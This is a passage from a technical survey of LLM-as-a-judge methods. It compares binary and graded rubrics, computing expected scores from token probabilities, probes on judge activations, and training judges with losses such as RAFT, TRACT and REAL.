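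Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, and 38 to 58 percent of the time on four graded criteria. Exact matches are easier with two options than with five, however, and 85 to 93 percent of the graded ratings were within one level of the reference. They advise using yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold, and graded scales for differences of degree, such as how natural a reply sounds. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also found that checklists do not always improve evaluation.

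In an experiment by Gondara and colleagues, a single accept-or-reject verdict on overall quality left several answers tied for first place on 77 to 78 percent of prompts. Judging several criteria separately reduces ties, since accept-or-reject verdicts on five criteria allow six different totals.

Position bias can persist even with only two options. When Xu and colleagues cut the rubric to two listed levels, Gemma 3 27B's bias score was 0.172, equivalent to choosing one position about 59 percent of the time. *AutoChecklist* (2026) recommends checklists partly because they avoid the position bias of pairwise comparison. A direct question with no list of described options may behave differently from a two-level rubric.

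A rubric can also combine the two formats. *LH-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long office tasks, keeps a 1–5 scale but separates its levels by facts a judge can check, such as whether the agent created one file before another.

### What the sum of the criteria assumes

Adding up yes-or-no answers brings back the question of spacing. A plain count treats every criterion as an equal step in quality. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, uses weights instead:

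$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_r w_r y_r}{\sum_r w_r},$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *r* and 0 if it does not, and *w* is the importance that a human annotator gave that criterion.

Suppose a medical answer should state the correct dose, warn about side effects, be clear and be polite. Answer X fails only on the dose, and answer Y fails on clarity and politeness. With equal weights, X wins 0.75 to 0.50. If the judge's verdicts stay the same but the dose has a weight of 3 and each of the others a weight of 1, Y wins 0.67 to 0.50.

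Such choices are harder to see when a rubric's criteria differ in how many score levels they describe. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria, some of which describe three levels and others only the lowest and highest. The criterion for appropriate register describes only 0 and 5, so if a judge uses just those two scores, its choice between them changes the total by five points.

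Weights can also reflect how reliably a judge can check each criterion, not just its importance. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights ignore this, since a judge can check length more dependably than tone. Refining the weights may matter less than choosing good criteria. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from more elaborate weighting. However, its simplest method already weighted criteria by importance, so the result does not show that equal weights would do as well.

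If one answer meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. For other pairs, recomputing the totals with a few plausible sets of weights shows whether the order holds.

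## Computing a score from token probabilities and activations

Before a judge writes a rating, it computes a probability for every rating it could write. If those probabilities are available, they can be used to compute a finer score than the printed digit without changing the scale or the rubric. This is usually the expected score, the average of the allowed ratings weighted by their probabilities.

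### From log-probabilities to an expected score

The first step is to find the score position, the place in the output where the judge writes its rating. If the reply is only a number, this is the first token. If the reply is an explanation followed by something like "Score: [4]", it is the token after the opening bracket. A program has to search for "Score: [" because the explanation may contain other numbers.

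The next step is to collect the probability of every allowed rating at that position. Many vocabularies have more than one token for the same rating, such as "4" with and without a leading space, and their probabilities should be added. For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and divides the "yes" total by the sum of both.

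Ratings need the same division, known as renormalization, because some of the probability always goes to tokens that are not ratings. If *p*ₖ is the collected probability of rating *k*, the expected score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.20 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, and the remaining 0.20 to words that would begin a sentence. The weighted sum of the ratings is 3.2, and dividing it by their total probability, 0.80, gives an expected score of 4. Without the division, the answer would score lower only because the judge was more likely to start with a sentence. The formula printed by Girrbach and colleagues omits this division. If the ratings together hold only a few percent of the probability, the judge was probably about to write something else, and it is safer to discard the score than to scale it up.

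Judges have used this method since at least *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of evaluation steps and a form to fill in with a rating. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid the many ties that whole-number ratings produce. On news summaries, weighting the ratings by their probabilities raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human ratings but lowered its Kendall's tau. They attribute the drop to the way tau handles ties, which can inflate the correlation for a judge that often gives tied scores.

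### Longer numbers and missing probabilities

Reading a single position is enough only if every rating is a single token. This was the case in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o, whose tokenizer has one token for each integer from 0 to 100, rated each answer on that scale for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers' code took the 20 most probable tokens, kept those that were numbers from 0 to 100, and averaged the numbers, weighted by their renormalized probabilities. It discarded the result if the numbers held less than a quarter of the total probability.

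Many open models write numbers digit by digit, so a program that looks only at the first position counts a 10 as a 1. The probability of a longer rating is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For 85, this is the probability of an "8", times the probability of a "5" after the "8", times the probability that the number then ends. The last factor matters whenever a longer rating starts with a shorter one, as 85 starts with 8.

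On a 0–100 scale, a developer who runs the model locally needs eleven sets of token probabilities: one at the first position, one after each of the digits 1 to 9, and one after "10". The model has to process the long prompt they share only once, so the extra computation is small.

A commercial service usually reports alternatives for each token based only on the tokens the judge actually wrote before it. Suppose the judge writes 85, and the probabilities for the first digit were 0.6 for 8, 0.3 for 7 and 0.1 for 9. The service reports which second digits were likely after the 8, but not after the 7 or the 9. Each of those unknown digits could be anything from 0 to 9, so the expected score is uncertain by up to 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 points. A single-digit scale, such as 0 to 9 or 1 to 5, avoids the problem.

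Services also limit how many alternatives they return, often to 20. This hardly matters for five ratings, but on a 0–100 scale at least 81 of the 101 ratings will be missing. The total probability of the returned tokens shows how much the missing ratings could matter. If the returned ratings hold 0.97 of the probability and average 85, they contribute 0.97 × 85, or 82.45 points. The missing 0.03 can add between 0 and 3 points, so the true value lies between 82.45 and 85.45. Renormalizing gives 85, which assumes that the missing ratings have the same average as the returned ones.

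When a service returns no log-probabilities, one can instead request the rating many times at temperature 1 and average the results. Liu and colleagues drew 20 samples per rating from GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time.

Averaging sampled ratings is less precise than computing the expected score from token probabilities with the same number of calls. Suppose a judge gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.30. The expected score is 4.05, which can be computed from the token probabilities after one call. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.18, and the average of 100 samples about 0.08. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) also describes sampling as effective but more expensive.

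The temperature also affects the average, because lowering it makes the most probable rating even more likely. At 0.7, the same judge's samples would average 4.13 in the long run instead of 4.05.

### The mean against the mode

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of the expected score with the mode score. The mean of the distribution consistently beat the mode in pointwise and pairwise judging, and in listwise judging, where the judge sees several answers at once. Taking the mean requires no training and, where the probabilities are available, no further calls to the judge.

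Yasunaga and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B as a judge on 4,000 human ratings from 0 to 10, then used it to pick the best of 200 answers to each prompt. With so many candidates, several often received a 9. Replacing whole-number scores with expected scores raised the judge's accuracy from 66.9 to 84.6 percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

Some of this gain may come from how the benchmark counts ties. If a tie counts as an error, a method that breaks ties at random gets about half of them right without using any information about the answers. But this cannot explain the whole improvement. With whole numbers, the judge failed on 33.1 percent of the pairs, so even if every failure had been a tie, breaking them at random would have raised accuracy to only about 83.5 percent. The judge's less probable ratings must therefore have contained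 some information about which answer was better.

Expected scores differ for almost every pair of answers, even pairs the judge cannot distinguish. A difference between 4.21 and 4.23 should therefore get the same checks as a difference between whole numbers, such as whether it remains after a neutral rewording of the prompt.

### Why written reasoning narrows the distribution

If the judge writes out its reasoning before the score, the probabilities at the score position depend on that reasoning. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error that the judge's reasoning identifies in half of the runs. The judge gives a 2 in those runs and a 5 in the others. In each run, almost all the probability at the score position is on one score, even though the ratings over many runs are evenly split between 2 and 5.

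The probability of a score *s* over all runs is

$$P(s) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(s \mid r),$$

where *r* stands for a piece of reasoning the judge might write. The token probabilities at the end of one run give only *P*(*s* | *r*), the distribution after that particular reasoning. In the example, this puts the expected score close to 2 or close to 5, although the average over all runs is 3.5. Finding that average takes several runs. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so even nine runs leave a standard error of 0.5.

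Wang, Zhang and Choi observed this narrowing. After written reasoning, the score distributions were often sharper and the mean was close to the mode. Leaving out the reasoning raised average pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points with the mean but by only 1.4 points with the mode. The reasoning had therefore removed information that the mean could otherwise have reflected.

The distribution can still be useful after a judge reasons. In an example from *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), a judge wrote a short explanation and then assigned a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4. The expected score of 3.38 shows that the choice was close, which a printed 3 would hide. But when a judge is as certain as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in Kumar and colleagues' tests, the expected score is rarely far from the printed one.

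Whether to ask the judge for reasoning depends on the task. Yasunaga and colleagues found that their trained judge did about as well without it. They left it out because using it with expected scores would have meant sampling several pieces of reasoning per answer and averaging over them. The extra sampling may be worthwhile when a judge has to check a calculation or trace an argument. One can then compute the expected score after each piece of reasoning and average the results.

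These findings come from models released in 2024 and early 2025 that could answer directly when told to. Many newer models reason before every reply, so users may be unable to get the distribution these models would give without reasoning.

### The equal-spacing objection

An expected score depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings, but an ordinal scale does not define how far apart those numbers should be. Suppose a judge is certain that answer X deserves a 3, and gives answer Y a 0.6 probability of deserving a 4 and a 0.4 probability of deserving a 1.

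| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mode score | 3 | 4 |
| Expected score with levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Expected score if the lowest level counts as 2.5 and the order stays the same | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Chance of receiving the higher rating | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With evenly spaced ratings, X has the higher expected score, although Y would receive the higher rating 60 percent of the time. The third row shows the case where the worst answers are not much worse than average ones, so the lowest level counts as 2.5 and the second level lies somewhere between 2.5 and 3. The order of the levels is unchanged, but Y now has the higher expected score, as it does whenever the lowest level counts as more than 1.5.

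The right spacing depends on what the scores mean, which can't be determined from the judge's probabilities. If a 1 means that a medical answer could injure someone, a 40 percent chance of a 1 is a good reason to prefer X, and the lowest level should perhaps count as less than 1. But if a 1 means only that the answer is dull, Y may be the better choice.

As with average ratings of whole systems, if one answer is at least as likely as another to reach each level of the scale, its expected score is at least as high however the levels are spaced. X is more likely than Y to receive at least a 2, but Y is more likely to receive at least a 4, so the order of their expected scores depends on the spacing.

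### Probability of superiority

A comparison can also avoid spacing altogether. The probability of superiority is the chance that a rating drawn from one answer's distribution is higher than a rating drawn from the other's, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{PS}(X, Y) = P(S_X > S_Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_X = S_Y).$$

The probability of superiority of Y over X is 0.6, whatever values the levels have. AUROC is the same calculation applied to two groups of answers, such as the correct and incorrect ones. The probability of superiority can also separate answers with the same mode score. For example, one answer might have probabilities of 0.51 for a 4 and 0.49 for a 5, and another 0.49 for a 3 and 0.51 for a 4. Both have a mode score of 4, but the first has a probability of superiority of 0.87 over the second.

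This measure counts a narrow win as much as a large one. It can also produce a cycle, in which no ranking of the answers agrees with all the pairwise results. Y beats X with probability 0.6. If a third answer, Z, receives a 5 with probability 0.4 and a 2 with probability 0.6, then Z beats Y with probability 0.64, but X beats Z with probability 0.6.

Ranking the answers by their average probability of superiority over the others removes the circle. Z then averages 0.52, X 0.50 and Y 0.48. This ranking still uses only the order of the levels, but it depends on which answers are in the group, so adding a fourth could change the order of the first three. The expected score avoids this problem because it is computed for each answer separately.

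A developer can compute both measures from the same probabilities without running the judge again. The spacing between scores probably matters little unless the two measures disagree, in which case someone has to decide how bad the lowest ratings are.

### TrustJudge

A judge's separate ratings of two answers can contradict its verdict when it compares them directly. Wang, Song and colleagues tried to reduce such conflicts by making the ratings finer. In TrustJudge, the judge rates an answer on a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one. The program then computes an expected score and converts it back to the shorter scale. (TrustJudge also has a method for pairwise comparison, which works separately.)

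TrustJudge was tested on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. A pair counted as a conflict if the ratings and the comparison favoured different answers, or if only one of them was a tie. The table shows the share of conflicts for TrustJudge, for printed ratings on a 5-point scale, and for an unrenormalized, G-Eval-style probability-weighted score.

| Judge | Printed rating (%) | G-Eval style (%) | TrustJudge (%) |
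|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the probabilities at all. For Llama 3.1 70B, the G-Eval-style score alone achieved 7.55 points of TrustJudge's 8.43-point improvement. In a test on 1,200 answers, with three judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a 5-point scale throughout, TrustJudge had no advantage over the G-Eval-style score. Averaged over eight task types and the three judges, the conflict rate was 23.3 percent with printed ratings, 20.1 percent with the G-Eval-style score and 20.6 percent with TrustJudge.

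The definition of a conflict also somewhat favours finer scores. If two answers have the same printed rating but the judge prefers one in a direct comparison, the pair is always a conflict. Breaking that tie at random would remove half of these conflicts. But when the direct comparison is a tie, any difference between the finer scores creates a conflict. A lower conflict rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the scores are more accurate.

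Wang, Song and colleagues found that about half the time, TrustJudge's score was closer than the printed rating to a reference score checked by people. For the four judges in the table, the share ranged from 45 to 57 percent on the 5-point scale and from 52 to 56 percent on the 100-point scale.

TrustJudge also used the scores to choose preference pairs for training Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, was 24.2 percent with TrustJudge's 100-point scores and 20.9 percent with printed 5-point ratings. Correcting for answer length narrowed the gap to 20.5 against 19.1 percent. The experiment changed both the scale and the way of reading the score, so it does not separate their effects.

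### A problem in TrustJudge's printed formula

The formula that Wang, Song and colleagues print for the expected score, before conversion to the shorter scale, is

$$S' = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,e^{p_j}}{\sum_k e^{p_k}},$$

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of the rating *s*ⱼ. This applies softmax to probabilities, although softmax is meant for logits. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, *e*^*p* lies between 1 and about 2.72. A rating that the judge considers impossible still receives a weight of 1.

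On a scale from 1 to 100, these weights pull every score towards the middle. If the judge is certain of a 90, that rating has a weight of 2.72 and each of the other 99 has a weight of 1, so the score is about 51.2. If it is certain of a 100, the score is 51.3, and if it is certain of a 1, the score is 49.7.

The formula usually ranks answers correctly, but not always. An answer whose probability is split evenly between 90 and 100 has an expected score of 95, so it should rank above one that is certain to receive a 90. The printed formula gives the first answer 51.07 and the second 51.17, because exponentiation favours concentrated distributions.

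The formula may be a misprint. The accompanying text describes converting the probabilities to logits before applying softmax. If those logits are the natural logarithms of the probabilities, softmax simply renormalizes the probabilities, and the result is the ordinary expected score. The appendix defines the score as an ordinary expectation, and Wang, Song and colleagues describe their released software in the same way. Conflict rates cannot show which version was used, because they depend on the order of the scores, which both versions mostly preserve.

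Anyone who reuses the software can check it with one artificial input that puts all the probability on 90. The score before conversion should then be 90.

The printed conversion to the 5-point scale also has an error. It multiplies the score by 4/99 without shifting it, so a 100 becomes 4.04 instead of 5, and a 1 becomes 0.04 instead of 1. This keeps the order of the answers but affects any comparison with human ratings.

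### Expected scores, the probability of "yes" and probes

The expected score is one of three remedies that Girrbach and colleagues tested for the unstable and tied ratings they had found. For the second, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. For the third, they trained probes on the judge's activations (the model's internal numbers) at the position where it would write the rating.

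They compared these scores with printed ratings from 1 to 10 on ten sets of answer pairs with a known preference, and broke ties between printed ratings at random. The table shows average accuracy. The probes in the table were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers in the Tülu preference dataset.

| Judge | Printed 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
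| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

For three of the five judges, the expected score was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the printed rating. Random tie-breaking already gave the printed ratings credit for half of their ties, so this gain comes from information in the probabilities. The probability of "yes" was more accurate than the printed rating for Phi-4 and Qwen3, slightly less accurate for Llama, and clearly less accurate for Selene.

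The expected score failed for the other two judges, Prometheus and Qwen3. Prometheus, which was trained specifically for grading, did not follow the new prompts, so there were no usable probabilities where the score should have been. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities.

Tokenization may also have played a part. Qwen models write numbers digit by digit, and the method reads only the next token, so it would count a likely 10 as a likely 1. The best answers would then receive some of the lowest scores. This explanation is a guess, but it fits a further test in which Qwen3's expected scores ranked answers slightly in reverse. Llama 3 has a single token for 10, so it would not have had this problem. A developer can avoid the problem by using a 1–5 scale or by including the second digit in the calculation.

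In that further test, 22 models answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini ranked the answers to each prompt. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each judge's scores and that ranking.

| Judge | Printed 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
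| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.25 | – | −0.05 | 0.36 |

Expected scores helped more here for Llama, raising its correlation by half. Ranking 22 answers on ten levels guarantees many ties, so a finer score can improve the ranking more. However, the reference ranking came from another model, and none of the correlations reached 0.5.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the aim was to match individual ratings from 1 to 5. On seven sets of such ratings by people or GPT-4, the average correlation for Phi-4 was 0.59 with either printed or expected scores. For Llama it was 0.61 with printed scores and 0.60 with expected ones, and for Selene it was 0.63 and 0.64. The probability of "yes" can show which of two answers is better, but it was usually close to 0 or 1, so it gave little information about how good either one was. As a result, its average correlation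 for these judges was lower, at 0.52 or 0.53.

Probes can recover information that a judge's output does not show, as they did for Prometheus, but they need training data. Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without human or GPT-4 labels, by treating strong models' answers as good and weak models' answers as bad. These probes did about as well as those trained on Tülu on the answer pairs, but their correlations on the ranking test were lower, at 0.33 instead of 0.43 for Phi-4 and 0.37 instead of 0.46 for Qwen3. The Tülu probes may have benefited because the test prompts came from the same dataset.

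Gulati and Wunder tested more directly whether a probe still works when the data change. Three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then judged whether their own solutions were correct. The probes learned from solutions marked correct or incorrect.

When a person could review only the 5 percent of solutions with the lowest scores, the probes found more errors than the probability of "yes" in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the probe found 48.7 percent of the errors and the probability of "yes" found 26.3 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, the figures were 17.0 and 15.7 percent.

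Summary measures can hide such differences. AUROC, for example, averages over every possible review limit, but a reviewer uses only one. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.858 for the probe and 0.873 for the probability of "yes", a gap that chance could explain. Yet within the 5 percent review limit, the probe found 40.2 percent of the errors and the probability of "yes" found 30.8 percent.

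The probes did poorly on the dataset they were not trained on. Llama 3.1 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.595 when trained on GSM8K. The probability of "yes", which needs no training, reached 0.696. It beat the transferred probe in five of the six combinations. The models' numerical precision and the maximum solution length also differed between the datasets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause. Gulati and Wunder therefore advise testing a probe on labelled answers from the setting where it will be used, and using the judge's own probability when there are no such answers.

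## Training a judge with distance-aware losses or a numeric output layer

The expected score extracts more information from a judge without changing it. A developer who has the model's weights and a set of rated answers can also train the judge, penalizing large errors more than near misses. Some methods keep the score token and change only the loss or the reward. Others add a numeric output layer, which produces the rating directly as a number instead of a token.

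### Two number token losses

Zausinger and colleagues, who objected that cross-entropy assumes a nominal scale, proposed two additions to it. Both use only the number tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. Let *y* be the correct rating and *p*ₖ the probability of rating *k*. The squared-error version penalises the gap between the correct rating and the expected score:

$$L_{\text{sq}} = \Big(y - \sum_k k\,p_k\Big)^2.$$

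The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With a single correct rating, all the probability has to move there, so the loss is simply the expected absolute error:

$$L_{\text{W}} = \sum_k p_k\,|k-y|.$$

Predictions A and B from the opening section have the same cross-entropy, but both new losses give them different values. The correct rating is 4, and the table adds a prediction C that assigns no probability to 4.

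| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.3 on 3, 0.4 on 4, 0.3 on 5 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B: 0.6 on 1, 0.4 on 4 | 0.916 | 3.24 | 1.8 |
| C: 0.5 on 3, 0.5 on 5 | infinite | 0 | 1.0 |

B has an expected score of 2.2, which is 1.8 below the correct rating, so its squared loss is 1.8² = 3.24. A and C both have an expected score of exactly 4, so the squared version gives each a loss of zero. It also gives zero loss to a probability of 0.25 on 1 and 0.75 on 5, because errors above and below the correct rating cancel before the squaring. They cannot cancel in the Wasserstein version, where each distance is made positive before summing.

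The total loss keeps the cross-entropy term, which rules out C. C's expected score is right, so C would do harm only if one used the printed score, which is always wrong by one point. *DEL* uses the Wasserstein version because it is generally more accurate.

Results outside judging are mixed. In *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behaviour, adding a number token loss improved numeric and probability predictions and increased computation by about 1 percent. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested the Wasserstein version on several tasks. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of two small Qwen2.5 models by about one point each, but lowered that of SmolLM3 3B by 3.7 points and Llama 3 8B by 7.6. It improved all four models tested on reading the time from pictures of clocks, by 7 to 22 points.

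The two models that did worse on GSM8K have a separate token for every integer up to 999. If the correct token is 4, a probability of 0.01 on 900 adds almost 9 to the loss, which may outweigh the rest of the loss. But Llama 3.2 Vision has the same kind of tokenizer and still improved at reading clocks, so this can't be the whole explanation. Including only the allowed ratings in the loss can avoid the problem when training a judge.

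### Regression-aware fine-tuning

*Regression Aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) argued that a model should output the number with the smallest expected error under its own probabilities. For squared error, that number is the expected score. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model on the squared error of its expected score, a method they call regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*.

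RAFT's formula looks like the squared number token loss, with two differences. In its basic form, RAFT replaces cross-entropy instead of adding to it. It also uses the probabilities without rescaling them to sum to 1, a detail that *RELISH* (2026) states when it uses RAFT as a baseline. Suppose the correct rating is 4 and a judge gives "5" a probability of 0.8, with the remaining 0.2 on ordinary words. The loss is zero because 0.8 × 5 = 4, but reading the score with the usual renormalization would give 5. The formula used to read the score should therefore match the one used in training.

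In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) tested RAFT on judging. They trained Mistral 7B on Feedback Collection, about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 wrote everything, including the answers and their scores from 1 to 5. They evaluated it on Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source but has new rubrics, and on three sets of chat answers: FLASK, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench.

Without written reasoning, cross-entropy training with printed scores gave an average Pearson correlation of 0.488 with the reference scores. RAFT reached 0.623, compared with 0.591 for Prometheus 2 7B, which starts from the same Mistral model and was trained on additional pairwise data. The comparison with cross-entropy changed both the loss and the way of reading the score, so it does not show how much each contributed.

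### TRACT adds written reasoning

RAFT as described so far produces a score with no explanation. TRACT, the method that gives Chiang and colleagues' work its title, trains the judge to write its reasoning and then a score. Its loss is

$$L = \lambda\,(\hat{y}-y)^2 - \log p(\text{reasoning, score}),$$

where *ŷ* is the expected score after the reasoning and λ sets the weight of the squared error. The last term is ordinary cross-entropy, which teaches the judge to write.

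Training has two stages. In stage one, the model learns from GPT-4's reasoning and scores, then writes its own reasoning and score for every training answer. Chiang and colleagues keep this reasoning but replace the model's scores with the original ones. In stage two, they return to the Mistral model as it was before stage one and train it on the new reasoning and original scores, using the same loss.

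They rewrote the reasoning because training on GPT-4's reasoning did not prepare the judge to score from its own. After stage one, the judge's root-mean-square error on the training answers was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it was given its own. It had apparently learned to infer the score from GPT-4's explanations, which it would never have in use. After stage two, the error was 0.45 with either the training reasoning or freshly written reasoning.

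The table gives the average Pearson correlation for each combination that Chiang and colleagues tried with Mistral.

| Reasoning used in training | Loss | Score read as | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.488 |
| None | RAFT | Expected | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.557 |
| GPT-4's | TRACT | Expected | 0.556 |
| The model's own | Cross-entropy | Printed | 0.521 |
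| The model's own | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| The model's own | TRACT | Expected | 0.650 |

The last three rows separate the effect of changing the loss from the effect of changing how the score is read. With the same training, reading the expected score instead of the printed one raised the correlation by 0.096. Changing the loss added another 0.033, about a quarter of the total improvement. With GPT-4's reasoning, making both changes did not raise the correlation.

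It is less obvious why the expected score helped so much here, since written reasoning usually narrows the score distribution and leaves little for the average to recover. One likely reason is that stage two pairs the model's reasoning with the original score even when that reasoning pointed to a different one. From such examples the model should learn to spread probability over several plausible scores, and printing a single score discards that information.

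Other changes to the recipe made the judge worse. Starting stage two from the stage-one model instead of the untrained one lowered the correlation to 0.515. Training with cross-entropy first and then with the squared error alone produced a judge that often could not finish its reasoning, or never wrote the phrase that introduces the score. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACT beat cross-entropy training with reasoning and printed scores by 0.100.

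Averaging over several pieces of reasoning improved the judge trained with cross-entropy but hardly improved TRACT, so TRACT is most attractive when there is time for only one run per answer.

### REAL adds reinforcement learning

TRACT treats all the reasoning that the model wrote for stage two as equally good. REAL, by Zhang and colleagues, rewards reasoning that leads to a better score. For each training answer, the judge writes 16 pieces of reasoning. Each earns the reward

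$$r = -(\hat{y}-y)^2 + \lambda \log p(y),$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the correct score after that reasoning. Training then makes reasoning with an above-average reward more likely. It also adjusts the score probabilities directly, which is possible because the reward is a smooth function of them.

A reward that uses the judge's score probabilities can distinguish runs that print the same score. Suppose the correct score is 5 and two runs both print 5, but their expected scores are 4.99 and 4.70. A reward based on the printed score is the same for both runs, while one based on the squared error of the expected score penalizes the first by 0.0001 and the second by 0.09.

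The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average rating given all the information available to the judge. Zhang and colleagues also prove that this prediction has the highest possible Pearson correlation, but correlation does not measure whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

REAL used the same training set and four tests as TRACT. The table gives average Pearson correlations, all computed from expected scores. The untrained Mistral model had a short warm-up because it failed to follow the format without one.

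| Training | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| RAFT, with GPT-4's reasoning | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

The RAFT row is a weak baseline because it comes from training on GPT-4's reasoning. Chiang and colleagues also got 0.556 with Mistral in that setting, but their RAFT without reasoning reached 0.623. REAL's lead over TRACT, 0.047 for Mistral and 0.039 for Qwen3-8B, is a fairer measure of its benefit.

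That lead comes entirely from the three tests that differ from the training data. For Mistral, the correlation rose from 0.521 to 0.593 on MT-Bench and from 0.562 to 0.633 on Vicuna Bench, but fell slightly on Feedback Bench, from 0.939 to 0.932.

The ablations with Mistral show where the improvement came from:

- Rewarding the squared error of the printed score gave 0.634, barely above the 0.632 of the TRACT model from which training started. Distance alone did not help when the reward ignored the probabilities.
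- Switching off the direct adjustment of the score probabilities still left 0.673, so most of the gain came from better reasoning.
- Removing the term for the probability of the correct score lowered the result to 0.660. That term is cross-entropy on the score.
- With 4 pieces of reasoning per answer instead of 16, the correlation was only 0.637.

These figures come from the same four tests as the main results, so the choice of settings may make REAL look slightly better than it is. Training took about 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 500 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

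### Rewarding the whole number

The methods described so far suit ratings that fit in one token. When ratings on a 0–100 scale are written digit by digit, a token-level distance ignores place value, so if the correct rating is 50, it penalises 60 and 51 equally. Zuo and colleagues add that neighbouring numbers can differ in several digits, as 49 and 50 do, which can make a small error look like a large one.

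In December 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed letting the model write the complete number, then converting it to a value and using the negative squared error as the reward. They tested this on 100 tabular datasets with a small network that wrote each value as eight binary digits. They first trained the network with cross-entropy, then continued training with each alternative in turn, and averaged 128 sampled predictions per case.

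| Output and training | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Scalar layer, squared error | 0.556 |
| Histogram layer | 0.544 |
| Digits, cross-entropy only | 0.533 |
| Digits, plus squared number token loss | 0.532 |
| Digits, plus Wasserstein number token loss | 0.531 |
| Digits, plus whole-number reward | 0.515 |

A histogram layer gives a probability for each of many narrow ranges of values. The token losses made almost no difference, while the whole-number reward reduced the error by about 3 percent. In REAL, a reward based on the printed score brought no improvement, but its 1–5 scale has only five values, whereas eight binary digits can express 256. Samples from the finer scale rarely all agree, so their rewards still distinguish better predictions from worse ones.

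The result also depended on the training algorithm. With ten possible digits instead of two, GRPO, a common algorithm, made the model worse. Chen and colleagues traced this mainly to a step that divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

Training with this reward can narrow the score distribution, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use it. In one dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, fell by more than half during training. The distribution from a judge trained this way would probably reflect less of the judge's uncertainty.

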